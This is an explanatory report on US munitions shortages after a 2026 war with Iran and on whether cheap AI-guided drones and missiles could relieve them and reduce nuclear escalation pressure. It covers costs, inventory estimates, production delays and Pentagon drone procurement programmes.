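# Would cheap AI-guided munitions ease weapons shortages and the pressure toward nuclear war?

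## What are cheap AI-guided munitions, and what does it mean to run out of weapons?

A munition is a weapon that can be used only once, such as a shell, a bomb, a missile, or a drone that destroys itself on its target. An aircraft can fly many missions, but someone has to build a replacement for each bomb it drops. Cheap AI-guided munitions are drones and small missiles built largely from commercial parts, with onboard software that can recognise a target and steer the weapon into it. They cost from about $500 for a small quadcopter to a few hundred thousand dollars for a simple cruise missile. Most of the missiles the United States relies on for long-range strike and missile defence cost between $1 million and $30 million each.

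Interest in cheap munitions has grown as stocks of expensive ones have shrunk. In 2026 the United States fought a 39-day air campaign against Iran. The war used up between a third and a half of the US stock of each of seven important missile types, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Strategists worry that a nuclear-armed state that runs out of conventional weapons will find nuclear ones more tempting. If so, weapons that factories can make by the thousand might lower the risk of nuclear war, though they might also raise it in other ways.

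### Strike weapons and interceptors

Strike weapons hit things on land or at sea. Interceptors destroy incoming missiles and drones.

The simplest strike weapon in this report is the guided bomb. The American JDAM is a tail kit that makes an unguided bomb accurate. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38*, half of these bombs land within five metres of the aim point when satellite navigation works, and within thirty metres when it does not. But an aircraft has to come within about 15 miles of the target to drop one, which usually means flying into the enemy's air defences.

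A standoff missile avoids that by flying most of the way itself. Ships and submarines launch the Tomahawk, which has a range of over 1,000 nautical miles and a 1,000-pound warhead, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy requests $3 Billion for 785 Tomahawk missiles*. ClearanceJobs (2026) cites a CSIS price of $2.6 million, while the Navy's page, NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, lists $3.64 million for the newest version. Aircraft launch the JASSM, which also carries a 1,000-pound warhead. Army Recognition puts its range at about 230 miles, or more than 575 for the extended-range version.

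The most relevant interceptors here are Patriot and THAAD, which the US Army fires from the ground at ballistic missiles. They must hit a target falling at several times the speed of sound, and they destroy it mainly by colliding with it, so warhead weight is a poor measure of their capability. Interceptors that can do this are expensive: Small Wars Journal gives $3.9 million for the current Patriot missile, and CSIS figures in ClearanceJobs give $15.5 million for a THAAD and $28.7 million for the Navy's SM-3.

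The best-known cheap weapon is the Iranian Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone with a propeller, a small piston engine and a speed of about 180 km per hour. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* gives a price of $20,000 to $50,000, but nobody outside the factories knows the price precisely. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* collects estimates from $20,000 to about $80,000, the highest from an analyst who had inspected a captured drone's parts. The United States has also copied the design. Its LUCAS drone costs $55,000 and flies 500 miles, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*.

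FPV ("first-person view") drones are much smaller. They began as racing quadcopters, flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and Ukrainian soldiers turned them into weapons by strapping on anti-tank grenades. A typical one carries two kilograms for 20 km, according to an article by David Hambling in CTC Sentinel (2025), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. Builders can trade payload against range. In July 2026 an FPV drone hit a Russian target 110 km away, a record. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026), this took a denser battery, a targeting module, and a warhead of 800 grams instead of the usual five kilograms. It probably took a bolt-on wing as well. With these additions, the drone almost certainly cost more than the $500 in the headline.

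The low-cost cruise missile falls between the Shahed and the Tomahawk. One example is the Barracuda-500M, which its American maker, Anduril, says can carry 100 pounds for more than 500 nautical miles (The Aviationist, 2026). The US Air Force wants missiles of this class for around $218,000 each, compared with more than $1.3 million for a JASSM. But Air Force Times also reports a budget projection of $12.6 billion for 28,000 of them, or $450,000 each, so the lower figure is best read as a goal. The War Zone's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* notes that such missiles are getting hard to tell apart from long-range attack drones and decoys.

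| Class | Example | Price each | Range | Warhead | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | JDAM | $22,000 for the kit (2007 dollars) | up to 15 miles | 500–2,000 lb | U.S. Air Force |
| Standoff missile | Tomahawk | $2.6–3.6 million | over 1,150 miles | 1,000 lb | Defence Blog; ClearanceJobs and NAVAIR for price |
| Interceptor | Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | tens of miles | works mainly by collision | Small Wars Journal for price |
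| Interceptor | THAAD | $15.5 million | over 100 miles | works by collision | ClearanceJobs for price |
| Low-cost cruise missile | Barracuda-500M | $218,000 (goal) | over 575 miles | 100 lb | The Aviationist; Air Force Times for price |
| One-way attack drone | Shahed-136 | $20,000–50,000 | 620–1,550 miles | 45–110 lb | CSIS |
| FPV drone | basic quadcopter | under $500 | about 12 miles | 4–5 lb | CTC Sentinel |

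"Cheap" is a relative word. CSIS's study of the munitions industry sets the limit at $600,000, so a cruise missile and an FPV drone can both count as cheap, even though the drone costs less than a hundredth as much. Some interceptors are cheap too. The US Army has bought 13,000 Merops drones, at under $10,000 each, to intercept Shahed drones, but Merops cannot stop ballistic missiles.

### Remote control, AI guidance and AI targeting

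A weapon can guide itself without AI. A JDAM bomb steers to a set of coordinates using satellite navigation and motion sensors, and it will hit those coordinates even if the target has moved. The first Shahed drones Russia fired at Ukraine in 2022 worked in much the same way, following a route the crew had programmed before launch.

Under remote control, a person flies the weapon over a live link. Most FPV drones work this way, and their main weakness is that jamming, hills or distance can cut the link. A single FPV strike also takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Some crews avoid jamming by flying the drone on a long fibre-optic cable, which adds $200 or more to the cost and leaves less weight for the warhead. Remote control can also be an upgrade. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian engineers started with a drone that followed a fixed route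 and by early 2026 had given it a radio network, in which each drone relays signals for the others, so that operators can watch live video and redirect it in flight.

With AI guidance, software on the weapon itself recognises the target and steers towards it, usually for the last part of the flight. The operator picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies into it even if the link to the operator drops. The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, says Russia's Tyuvik drones work this way. Expensive missiles have had something similar for years. The JASSM, for example, uses an infrared camera to find its target at the end of its flight. The price has since fallen, and machine vision now adds only a few hundred dollars to an FPV drone, according to CTC Sentinel. But it is still an extra, and a great many of the cheap drones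 now in use have no AI guidance. The drone that set the 110 km record is flown manually by default, according to TechRadar.

Sources disagree about how far the software has gone beyond this. Hambling writes that the Ukrainian firm Saker makes systems that can find, select and attack targets with no human involved. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the weapon itself and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as complete autonomy.

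AI targeting software runs at headquarters rather than on the weapon. It sorts through sensor and intelligence data and proposes targets to commanders. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports from civilians into a single picture of the battlefield, and the Pentagon uses a system called Maven for intelligence and targeting. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once, while the same mistake by headquarters software causes harm only when a person acts on it. That safeguard is weaker when the person approves every target the software proposes.

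The two technologies also have opposite effects on weapons supply. If AI guidance raises the share of weapons that hit, an army can destroy the same targets with fewer of them, but if AI targeting finds more targets per day, the army has reasons to fire more.

### How a stock runs out

Suppose an army has a stock of S missiles, uses E of them a day and receives P new ones a day. If E is larger than P, the stock lasts

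S / (E − P) days.

If P is equal to E or larger, the stock never runs out.

In an invented example, an army starts a war with 1,000 long-range missiles, fires 30 a day and gets 5 a day from the factory. The stock falls by 25 a day and runs out after 40 days. From then on, the army can fire only the 5 that arrive each day. Doubling production to 10 a day would make the stock last only 50 days, while halving use to 15 a day would make it last 100. When firing far exceeds production, even a large proportional rise in output adds little time, and using another weapon for some of the targets adds much more.

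If the same army also has 50,000 guided bombs, drops 200 a day and receives 100 a day, the bombs will last 500 days. Combining the bombs and long-range missiles into one count would give 51,000 munitions, a net loss of 125 a day and enough for 408 days of war, even though the long-range missiles would run out on day 40.

The United States is in roughly this position. Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026) lists seven missile types that the Iran war depleted, all for long-range strike or missile defence. It also lists weapons that remain in good supply, including the JDAM and two air-to-air missiles that can shoot down drones and cruise missiles. An analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the real strategic risk comes from this unevenness, not from the total number of weapons fired. The severity of a shortage depends on whether another class of weapon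 can do the same job. CSIS points out that a JDAM matches a Tomahawk in precision and explosive power, so an air force willing to risk its pilots can use bombs instead. Missile defence has far fewer substitutes. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there are "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. The Pentagon is looking for a ballistic missile interceptor that costs under $750,000, but it does not have one yet.

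The formula leaves out at least two things. Armies do not fire at a constant rate, and for interceptors E depends largely on how many missiles and drones the enemy launches. Armies also rarely fire down to zero. If the imaginary army keeps 600 of its 1,000 missiles for some other war, it has 400 to fire and reaches its limit on day 16. The American shortage is mostly of this kind. CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions left for any plausible turn in the war with Iran, and that the danger lay in a later war, especially one with China.

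### The nuclear terms

Nonstrategic nuclear weapons, often called tactical, are meant for use on or near the battlefield rather than against the enemy's homeland. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2019) describes them as having shorter ranges and lower yields than strategic weapons, and notes that past US-Russian arms control agreements did not limit them. American examples include the B61 bomb, which NATO fighter aircraft can carry. Russia has many more. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a US admiral's figure of up to 2,000 warheads and an independent estimate of 1,477. Russia openly describes them as a way to offset the superior conventional forces of the US and NATO. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance with a larger role for tactical weapons.

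A second-strike force is the set of nuclear weapons a government could still use to retaliate after being attacked, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. A government that trusts this force to survive can wait in a crisis, because it doesn't expect an enemy to be able to disarm it by striking first. If it loses that trust, it may feel pressure to fire before its weapons are destroyed.

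The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use a nuclear weapon. Leaders may not know where their own threshold is until they reach it. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and during the Cold War it threatened to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) explains that even limited use carried a risk of all-out nuclear war. American policymakers counted on that risk to deter the Soviet Union.

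Cheap AI-guided munitions could reduce the pressure toward nuclear war by easing weapons shortages. A government that still has thousands of usable conventional weapons does not yet have to choose between defeat and a nuclear strike. This works only if the cheap weapons arrive in time and can do the job of the missiles that ran out, and if an enemy's own cheap drones don't use up interceptors faster than the new weapons can relieve the shortage. The same weapons could also cause escalation in new ways. Small drones can reach bombers, radars and bases that a nuclear force depends on. Some of these also serve conventional forces, so an attacker may hit part of a nuclear deterrent without meaning to. And a leader who can fight without risking pilots or emptying the arsenal may be quicker to start a war or slower to end one.

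## How far did recent wars drain missile stocks, and why is refilling slow?

The size of the American missile stock is secret. The most detailed public estimates come from Mark Cancian and Chris Park, two CSIS analysts who have tracked seven types of missile through the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Three are strike weapons: the Tomahawk, the JASSM, and the Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), a new Army missile with a range of more than 500 km. The other four are interceptors: Patriot, THAAD, and the Navy's SM-3 and SM-6.

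CSIS published its first estimates in *Last Rounds?* in April, after a ceasefire had paused the fighting on day 39. The fighting later resumed, and in late July CSIS revised its figures for Patriot and THAAD. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) gave a broader update on 10 November.

The table compares the editions. The April figures come from Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026) for strike missiles and *Part 3* (2026) for interceptors. The July figures come from Korte in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, and the November figures come from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). The last column draws on CSIS's May estimates, as set out in Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, and on Scribner's September summary, *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (2026).

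| Missile | Prewar stock | Used in first 39 days | Later estimates | Back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 3,100+ | 1,000+ | a third gone (November) | late 2030 |
| JASSM | 4,400 | 1,100+ | a third gone (November) | by about mid-2027 |
| PrSM | 90 | 40–70 | | late 2026 |
| SM-3 | 410 | 130–250 | | early 2029 |
| SM-6 | 1,160 | 190–370 | | early 2029 |
| THAAD | 360, later 452 | 190–290 | 234–278 left (July); half gone (November) | late 2029 |
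| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | 759–827 left (July); two-thirds gone (November) | mid-2029 |

The shortages of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which have no substitute, are the most serious. The PrSM shortage is less serious than it looks because the Army had only just started buying the missile. It ordered 964 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, so the stock should soon be larger than it was before the war.

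### How CSIS counts secret missiles

CSIS estimates US missile stocks from the Pentagon's annual budget documents. The P-5 form lists how many missiles of each type the Pentagon bought and at what price, and the P-21 form lists when the factory delivers them. Cancian and Park add up the deliveries since 2005, assuming a missile lasts 20 years, and take off 5 percent for training and testing. Then they subtract the missiles that US forces fired in earlier wars and those the US sent to Ukraine from its own stocks.

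Missile use during the Iran war is harder to estimate. For Tomahawk and JASSM, CSIS relies on numbers that defence officials reportedly gave to newspapers. For interceptors, it combines Pentagon statements, data from the Gulf states, the list of units in the region and past firing practices, which is why its interceptor estimates span such wide ranges.

The estimate of the prewar THAAD stock rose from 360 interceptors in the April edition to 452 in July because the delivery schedule behind it changed. The April estimate used budget documents from June 2025, which scheduled no new THAAD deliveries to the United States until April 2027. Park explains that the next year's documents showed earlier orders already arriving. The Pentagon had apparently moved its own orders ahead of those of allies.

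Both totals can be roughly reconstructed from CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, which counted 534 THAAD interceptors delivered by mid-2025 and another 100 bought but not yet delivered. US forces fired about 150 in June 2025. Taking off 5 percent of the deliveries and then those 150 gives

534 × 0.95 − 150 ≈ 357

without the late orders, and

(534 + 100) × 0.95 − 150 ≈ 452

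with them. CSIS may have done the sum differently, but the fit is good enough to make the new delivery schedule the likely explanation.

The change makes it risky to compare editions. The April figures imply that between 70 and 170 THAAD interceptors were left at the ceasefire, while the July figure is 234 to 278. Comparing them would suggest that the stock had recovered during a war. The reported percentages also differ, but both are compatible with the July range. Army Times (2026) reported in July that the THAAD stock had fallen by 38 percent, while ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) put the fall at roughly half. From a baseline of 452, 278 left means a fall of 38 percent and 234 left means a fall of 48 percent.

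A US official told ABC News that the July figures roughly matched actual use, and Park reports that CNN's Pentagon sources put the use of Navy interceptors near the bottom of CSIS's range. But Reuters reported in August that US forces had fired "virtually all" their PrSMs and the older missiles that PrSM replaces, which is more than CSIS estimated. The Tomahawk baseline is also uncertain. Scribner cites a Washington Post range of 3,100 to 4,500. For the large stocks, the estimates are probably accurate to within a few hundred missiles. The THAAD stock is small enough that an error of a hundred would change the conclusion about how depleted it is.

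### How long would the Patriots last?

The middle of CSIS's range for Patriot use is 1,245 missiles in 39 days, or 32 a day. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 a year, and half of them go to allies, which leaves the United States about 325 a year, or 0.9 a day. (ABC News gives a lower figure of 183 a year.) By the rule from the previous section, the prewar stock would have lasted

2,330 / (32 − 0.9) ≈ 75 days.

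The roughly 800 missiles left in late July would last 26 days at the same rate of use. Lockheed plans to triple output to 2,000 a year by 2030. If it were already making that many and the United States supplied none to allies, the stock would last 30 days instead of 26.

Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but within a week its launches had fallen by 90 percent. An enemy that could keep up the opening pace would empty the interceptor stock much sooner than one firing at the war's average rate. But even slow fighting uses interceptors faster than factories replace them. Between the April ceasefire and late July, the Patriot stock fell by another 10 percent of its prewar level, or about two missiles a day, although the two sides were observing a ceasefire for much of that time.

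Production matters far more after the fighting stops. Replacing the 1,500 missing Patriots would take nearly five years at 325 a year, but nine months at 2,000 a year. CSIS's mid-2029 date falls in between because it counts on the 2027 budget's order for 3,203 missiles, which should start arriving in May 2029. That date may already be optimistic, since CSIS calculated it in May, before the summer's fighting.

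### The wars before this one

The stocks were low before February. In the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran launched around 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. The United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s to help shoot them down. According to CSIS, the United States has eight THAAD batteries with launcher space for 48 interceptors each, so filling every launcher once would take 384 of the 534 interceptors delivered. That left 150 for reloads, about as many as the United States used in the war.

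Fighting in the Red Sea drained stocks more slowly. From late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked merchant ships, and the US Navy fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors over roughly a year to defend them. It also fired at least 135 Tomahawks at Houthi targets. The Navy learned to shoot down drones with cheaper missiles, and its use of the expensive ones declined.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth mainly blame aid to Ukraine for the drain on missile stocks, saying that the Biden administration sent weapons there without replacing them. CSIS reviewed the Pentagon's list of 102 kinds of equipment sent to Ukraine, worth $85 billion, and found only four that US forces had also used in the air war against Iran. Most of the rest was for ground combat, such as artillery shells, trucks and anti-tank missiles. The important exception is the Patriot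 interceptor. Ukraine has received about 600 of them, though some came from Europe or straight from the factory and never counted as US stock. Most of the US supply of Stingers, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, also went to Ukraine.

The artillery aid showed how slowly American factories expand production, even for simple steel shells. The Pentagon tried to multiply its output of 155-millimetre shells and paid for a new plant in Mesquite, Texas. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found several problems at the plant, which had not made any shell parts.

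### Why refilling takes years

The clearest evidence that low prewar orders slow refilling comes from two missiles in the table. US forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawks and about 1,100 JASSMs, but the JASSM stock should recover within a year or so of the ceasefire, and the Tomahawk stock not until late 2030. The JASSM isn't notably easier to build. But the Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, so the production line was already at full capacity and hundreds more were on the way when the war began. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year, so that line makes fewer than 200 a year, although the manufacturer, Raytheon, is aiming for more than 1,000.

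Most of the delay goes back to decisions the Pentagon made after the Cold War. It stopped planning for a war with a great power and prepared instead for two short regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, which would need far fewer missiles. At a dinner in 1993, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, told the heads of the arms companies to merge or find other business. The number of prime contractors, the firms that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5. The survivors sized their factories for peacetime orders because the Pentagon regarded spare capacity as waste.

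Munitions also do badly in budget fights. A ship or an aircraft serves in plain view for 30 years, while a missile sits in a bunker until it expires unless there is a war. When the armed services needed money for something else, they often took it from munitions. Orders for THAAD and SM-3 swung up and down from year to year, which gave companies little reason to build bigger factories or keep trained workers. The swings also raised prices. The Pentagon proposed to end production of one version of the SM-3, and its price rose from about $9 million to nearly $24 million over three years of orders.

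Missiles take years to arrive even after they are funded. Park gives the example of the JASSMs in the 2027 budget. The fiscal year starts in October 2026, and the Pentagon needs about six months to sign a contract. The first missile arrives 36 months after the contract, in April 2030, and the last arrives in March 2031. CSIS puts the typical total at 52 months. Before the recent rush of orders, the wait for the first missile was about 24 months, so part of today's delay comes from the backlog of orders.

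Allies are waiting for the same missiles. Eighteen other countries use Patriot, and together with other partners they have ordered nearly 1,900 of the newest Patriot missile since 2020. Saudi Arabia ordered 360 THAAD interceptors in 2017 and is still waiting for some of them. Japan bought 400 Tomahawks to deter China and may now get them late. The Pentagon can refill its own stock faster by delaying deliveries to these buyers, as it seems to have done with THAAD, but that moves the shortage to countries that the United States has promised to help defend. Some may buy elsewhere, as Switzerland has already threatened to do.

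Some bottlenecks lie further down the supply chain. The Heritage Foundation's *Chapter 6* (2026), part of the conservative think tank's long study of a war with China, identifies rocket motors as a limit on several missile lines. It also counts about ten imported materials that munitions makers cannot replace, many of them from China. The United States makes no TNT of its own and buys it from Poland while the Army builds a new plant.

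The Pentagon has asked for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 budget and another $21 billion to replace what it fired at Iran, and the Army has turned a one-year Patriot contract into a seven-year deal worth $58 billion. Manufacturers have agreed to expand capacity, in the case of THAAD from 96 interceptors a year to 400, but Park warns that extra capacity won't raise production without orders. He and Cancian conclude that the main constraint is now time rather than money. POGO, a watchdog group that is often critical of Pentagon spending, is more pessimistic than CSIS and estimates that replacing what US forces fired will take four to seven years. That would only return stocks to prewar levels, which CSIS already considered too low for a war with China.

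### What the United States still has

On 3 September, President Trump wrote that the United States had "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition" and that reports of a shortage were "treasonous". Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said the people leaking such reports "deserve to be in jail". The Pentagon's spokesman said the military had everything it needed to carry out the president's orders.

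This is roughly right for many weapons. The United States has plenty of JDAMs, small glide bombs, and short-range missiles for helicopters and drones. These weapons hit most of the targets in Iran. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days and fired about 2,200 long-range missiles, so even if every missile had destroyed a separate target, they would account for only about a sixth of the total. Once the first strikes had broken Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly in close and drop bombs.

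The Congressional Research Service (2026) had already noted in March that when officials said there were enough munitions, they did not separate bombs from missiles and interceptors. Most of the plentiful weapons reach less than 300 miles, which Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, calls a range problem. In a war with China, aircraft using them would have to fly close to air defences that would take much longer to wear down than Iran's did.

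Parts of the government have also contradicted the denials. In September the Pentagon's inspector general told Congress that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" and put the cost of the munitions fired by the end of June at $22.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Defense Department's inspector says U.S. is facing munition shortfall*. JINSA (2026), a think tank that favours close US-Israeli defence ties, reports that an unnamed official told the Washington Post in July that the military did not have enough munitions "to safely sustain operations" in a wider war with Iran. The Pentagon has moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), and a lack of interceptors reportedly led Trump to call off a major attack in July.

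That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's view, repeated in November, that the United States has enough missiles to fight Iran again. The word "safely" may explain the difference. In July Park wrote that thin stocks might force commanders to take more risks, such as firing fewer interceptors at each incoming missile. An army can keep fighting that way, but more missiles will get through.

### Would it matter in a war with China?

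The Heritage study includes TIDALWAVE, a computer simulation of such a war that tracks fuel, munitions, ships and aircraft day by day, with fixed limits on how much the United States can move across the Pacific. In the simulation, US forces use up their initial stocks of key munitions in about 25 days. They are already short when the main phase of the war begins around day 30, and by about day 120 they can no longer fight effectively. The worst shortage is of the LRASM, a long-range anti-ship version of the JASSM. The factory makes 115 a year, and Heritage counts fewer than 250 in stock against a need for more than 1,000. It expects that stock to last about a week.

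Heritage published its analysis in January 2026, so it counts missiles that the United States has since fired at Iran. Heritage also has only moderate confidence in its timeline, because the real stocks are secret and nobody knows how well Chinese missiles would perform against American bases. It is somewhat reassured that many wargames also found that stocks would run out early. But wargames run outside government have to rely on public estimates of the same secret stocks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

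Building more missiles helps only if ships and aircraft survive to fire them and warships have a safe port in which to load them. In the simulation, the missile shortage seems to ease late in the war because so many of the ships and aircraft that would fire them are gone. Heritage calls this the "Launcher Paradox" and cites wargames in which 90 percent of allied aircraft are destroyed on the ground at the start. Warships that survive can't reload their missile tubes at sea, and may be away for weeks while they reload in port.

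Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (2026) accepts that the shortages are serious and that a war over Taiwan could empty the stocks within weeks, but argues that this doesn't make such a war much more likely. Xi Jinping would be risking his rule on an amphibious invasion, with an army whose senior officers he has just purged, against an opponent that has recently fought and won several campaigns. He would also have to consider China's economy and whether he could get Taiwan without a war. Brookings considers the number of American missiles a small factor by comparison. It adds that when states have taken advantage of a rival's distraction to attack, the rival has usually been tied down in a much larger war than the one with Iran. Japan, for example, moved into Southeast Asia after Germany had overrun France and the Netherlands. Brookings does expect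 smaller provocations, such as faster island-building in the South China Sea.

This is persuasive about the decision to start a war, but less so about what would happen if one started through an accident or a misjudgement. Brookings points out that the Iran war left American anti-ship missiles almost untouched, but by Heritage's count there were only enough of them for a week. Brookings also lists the danger of nuclear escalation among the reasons Xi should hesitate, since the United States still has many more nuclear weapons than China and has threatened to use them in past crises. As conventional stocks shrink, deterrence depends more on that nuclear threat.

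## How fast can cheap drones and missiles be built?

Ukraine and Russia now build many millions of FPV drones a year, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The Pentagon's main programme for buying the same kind of drone received 13,440 between March and late August 2026. Factories can build cheap weapons quickly, but American factories are not yet doing so.

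American figures are also easy to misread because they can refer to targets, agreements, orders or deliveries. Most of those in the hundreds of thousands are targets for future years. Officials also sign "framework agreements" with companies, which set the terms of future purchases but are not orders. An order commits money, and after delivery the military still has to inspect and accept the weapons.

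### Output by type of weapon

The gap is widest for FPV drones. The American programme received about 2,400 a month in its first five and a half months. Three million a year, a low reading of "many millions", would be 250,000 a month, about a hundred times as many. China could probably outbuild everyone. It could quickly reach an estimated 500,000 drones a month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Bloomberg* (2026). That figure is for capacity, not current output, but China already has the factories. The Chinese company DJI alone controls 90 percent of the consumer drone market, according to an industry figure in Robertson's *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025).

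American drones also cost more. A basic FPV drone costs under $500 in Ukraine, while the Pentagon planned to pay about $5,000 for each drone in its first batch. This tenfold difference is hard to reconcile with Roblin's claim that American costs are approaching those in Ukraine and Russia. The American drones may carry better equipment. But the Ukrainian price also depends on cheap Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so a country at war with China could not expect to pay so little.

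Prices are much closer for long-range one-way attack drones. The American LUCAS costs $55,000, near the middle of the estimates for the Shahed it copies, and CSIS says it went from concept to development in only 18 months. The difference is in volume. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 Geran-type drones a month, not counting decoys. The Pentagon said in November 2026 that it had delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

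More than 24,000 of the 25,000 systems in that announcement's headline were for defence against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). Still, the United States had almost no cheap attack drones until recently. Its first squadron of one-way attack drones went to the Middle East only in December 2025 (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026).

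For low-cost cruise missiles, the United States has plans to buy tens of thousands, but regular deliveries do not start until 2027.

### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's first attempt to buy such weapons in bulk was the Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023, with China in mind. She promised to field thousands of affordable drones within two years and to teach the Pentagon to buy them faster. The second promise may have been harder to keep, since new equipment often took more than ten years to reach the troops after the Pentagon signed a contract.

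When Hicks left office in January 2025, senior Pentagon officials told Robertson that Replicator was on schedule. Others who worked on it said that changing how the military fights would take far more money and much larger weapons orders. Press reports at the August 2025 deadline said the military had fielded hundreds of drones rather than thousands.

Defense Secretary Hegseth launched a larger programme, Drone Dominance, in July 2025, with a budget of about $1.1 billion. The Pentagon runs it as a series of competitions called Gauntlets. Military operators fly each company's drones, officials rank the results, and the highest-scoring companies get the largest orders. The programme has drawn in many new firms. Forty-nine companies took part in the trials for the second round, and of the 19 that advanced, eight were less than about four years old (Terrill, 2026, *How startups are reshaping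 the Pentagon's drone industry*).

The first round ended in March 2026, and the Pentagon announced that it would spend $150 million on 30,000 drones from 11 companies, or $5,000 each. It wanted half of them within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In June it accepted its first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more to the armed services, according to Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*. But by 25 August, after the deadline, the official tracker showed only 22,320 drones ordered and 60 percent of those delivered. The Pentagon had promised extra business to firms that delivered early, so it may have held back some of the 30,000 for bonus orders.

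Only three firms had delivered all their drones by then, and Bloomberg still counted three in mid-September. Neros, a Californian company founded by drone racers, finished first, and had practice from an earlier military order. It delivered 2,400 drones by early July and received an order for 2,000 more. Another firm, Ukrainian Defense Drones, had shipped all 2,000 of its drones, but the tracker listed every one as "pending inspection". Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found a problem with the parts or the paperwork was just slow.

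Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second round, held in Colorado in late summer. Neros received an order for 14,000 and Perennial Autonomy one for 8,000. The Neros drone has AI guidance for the last part of its flight. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, reports that Neros has received roughly $100 million in orders from the programme. That is about $5,400 per drone if it covers all 18,400 drones Neros has sold to the programme, or about $7,100 if it covers only the latest order. Officials say the second-round drones are cheaper than those in the first, but the Neros figures don't show a fall in price.

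Perennial's order is riskier. In August the tracker listed no deliveries from the first-round order that Perennial had taken over from another firm, although the company has supplied other attack drones directly to American units.

Sources give different goals for 2027. In December 2025 the Army expected about 340,000 drones over two years. Bloomberg's figure is now about 250,000 by the end of 2027, and Harper's is more than 200,000. The $1.1 billion budget may explain the decline. It would buy 340,000 drones at about $3,200 each or 200,000 at $5,500 each, and the higher price is close to what the Pentagon has been paying.

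Even the lowest goal, 200,000 drones, will be hard to reach on time. The first two rounds add up to 90,000 at most, so the last two would have to supply at least 110,000. The third round starts in spring 2027 and the fourth is due that autumn. If manufacturers deliver the final orders as slowly as they delivered the first, many of those drones will arrive in 2028.

Hegseth expects much larger numbers. In October 2026 he asked for roughly $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic weapons, and predicted that the Pentagon would handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later. The Pentagon had received only a small fraction of that many. He may have meant the fiscal year, which had begun two weeks earlier, but even then reaching the first number would require a very sharp rise in output.

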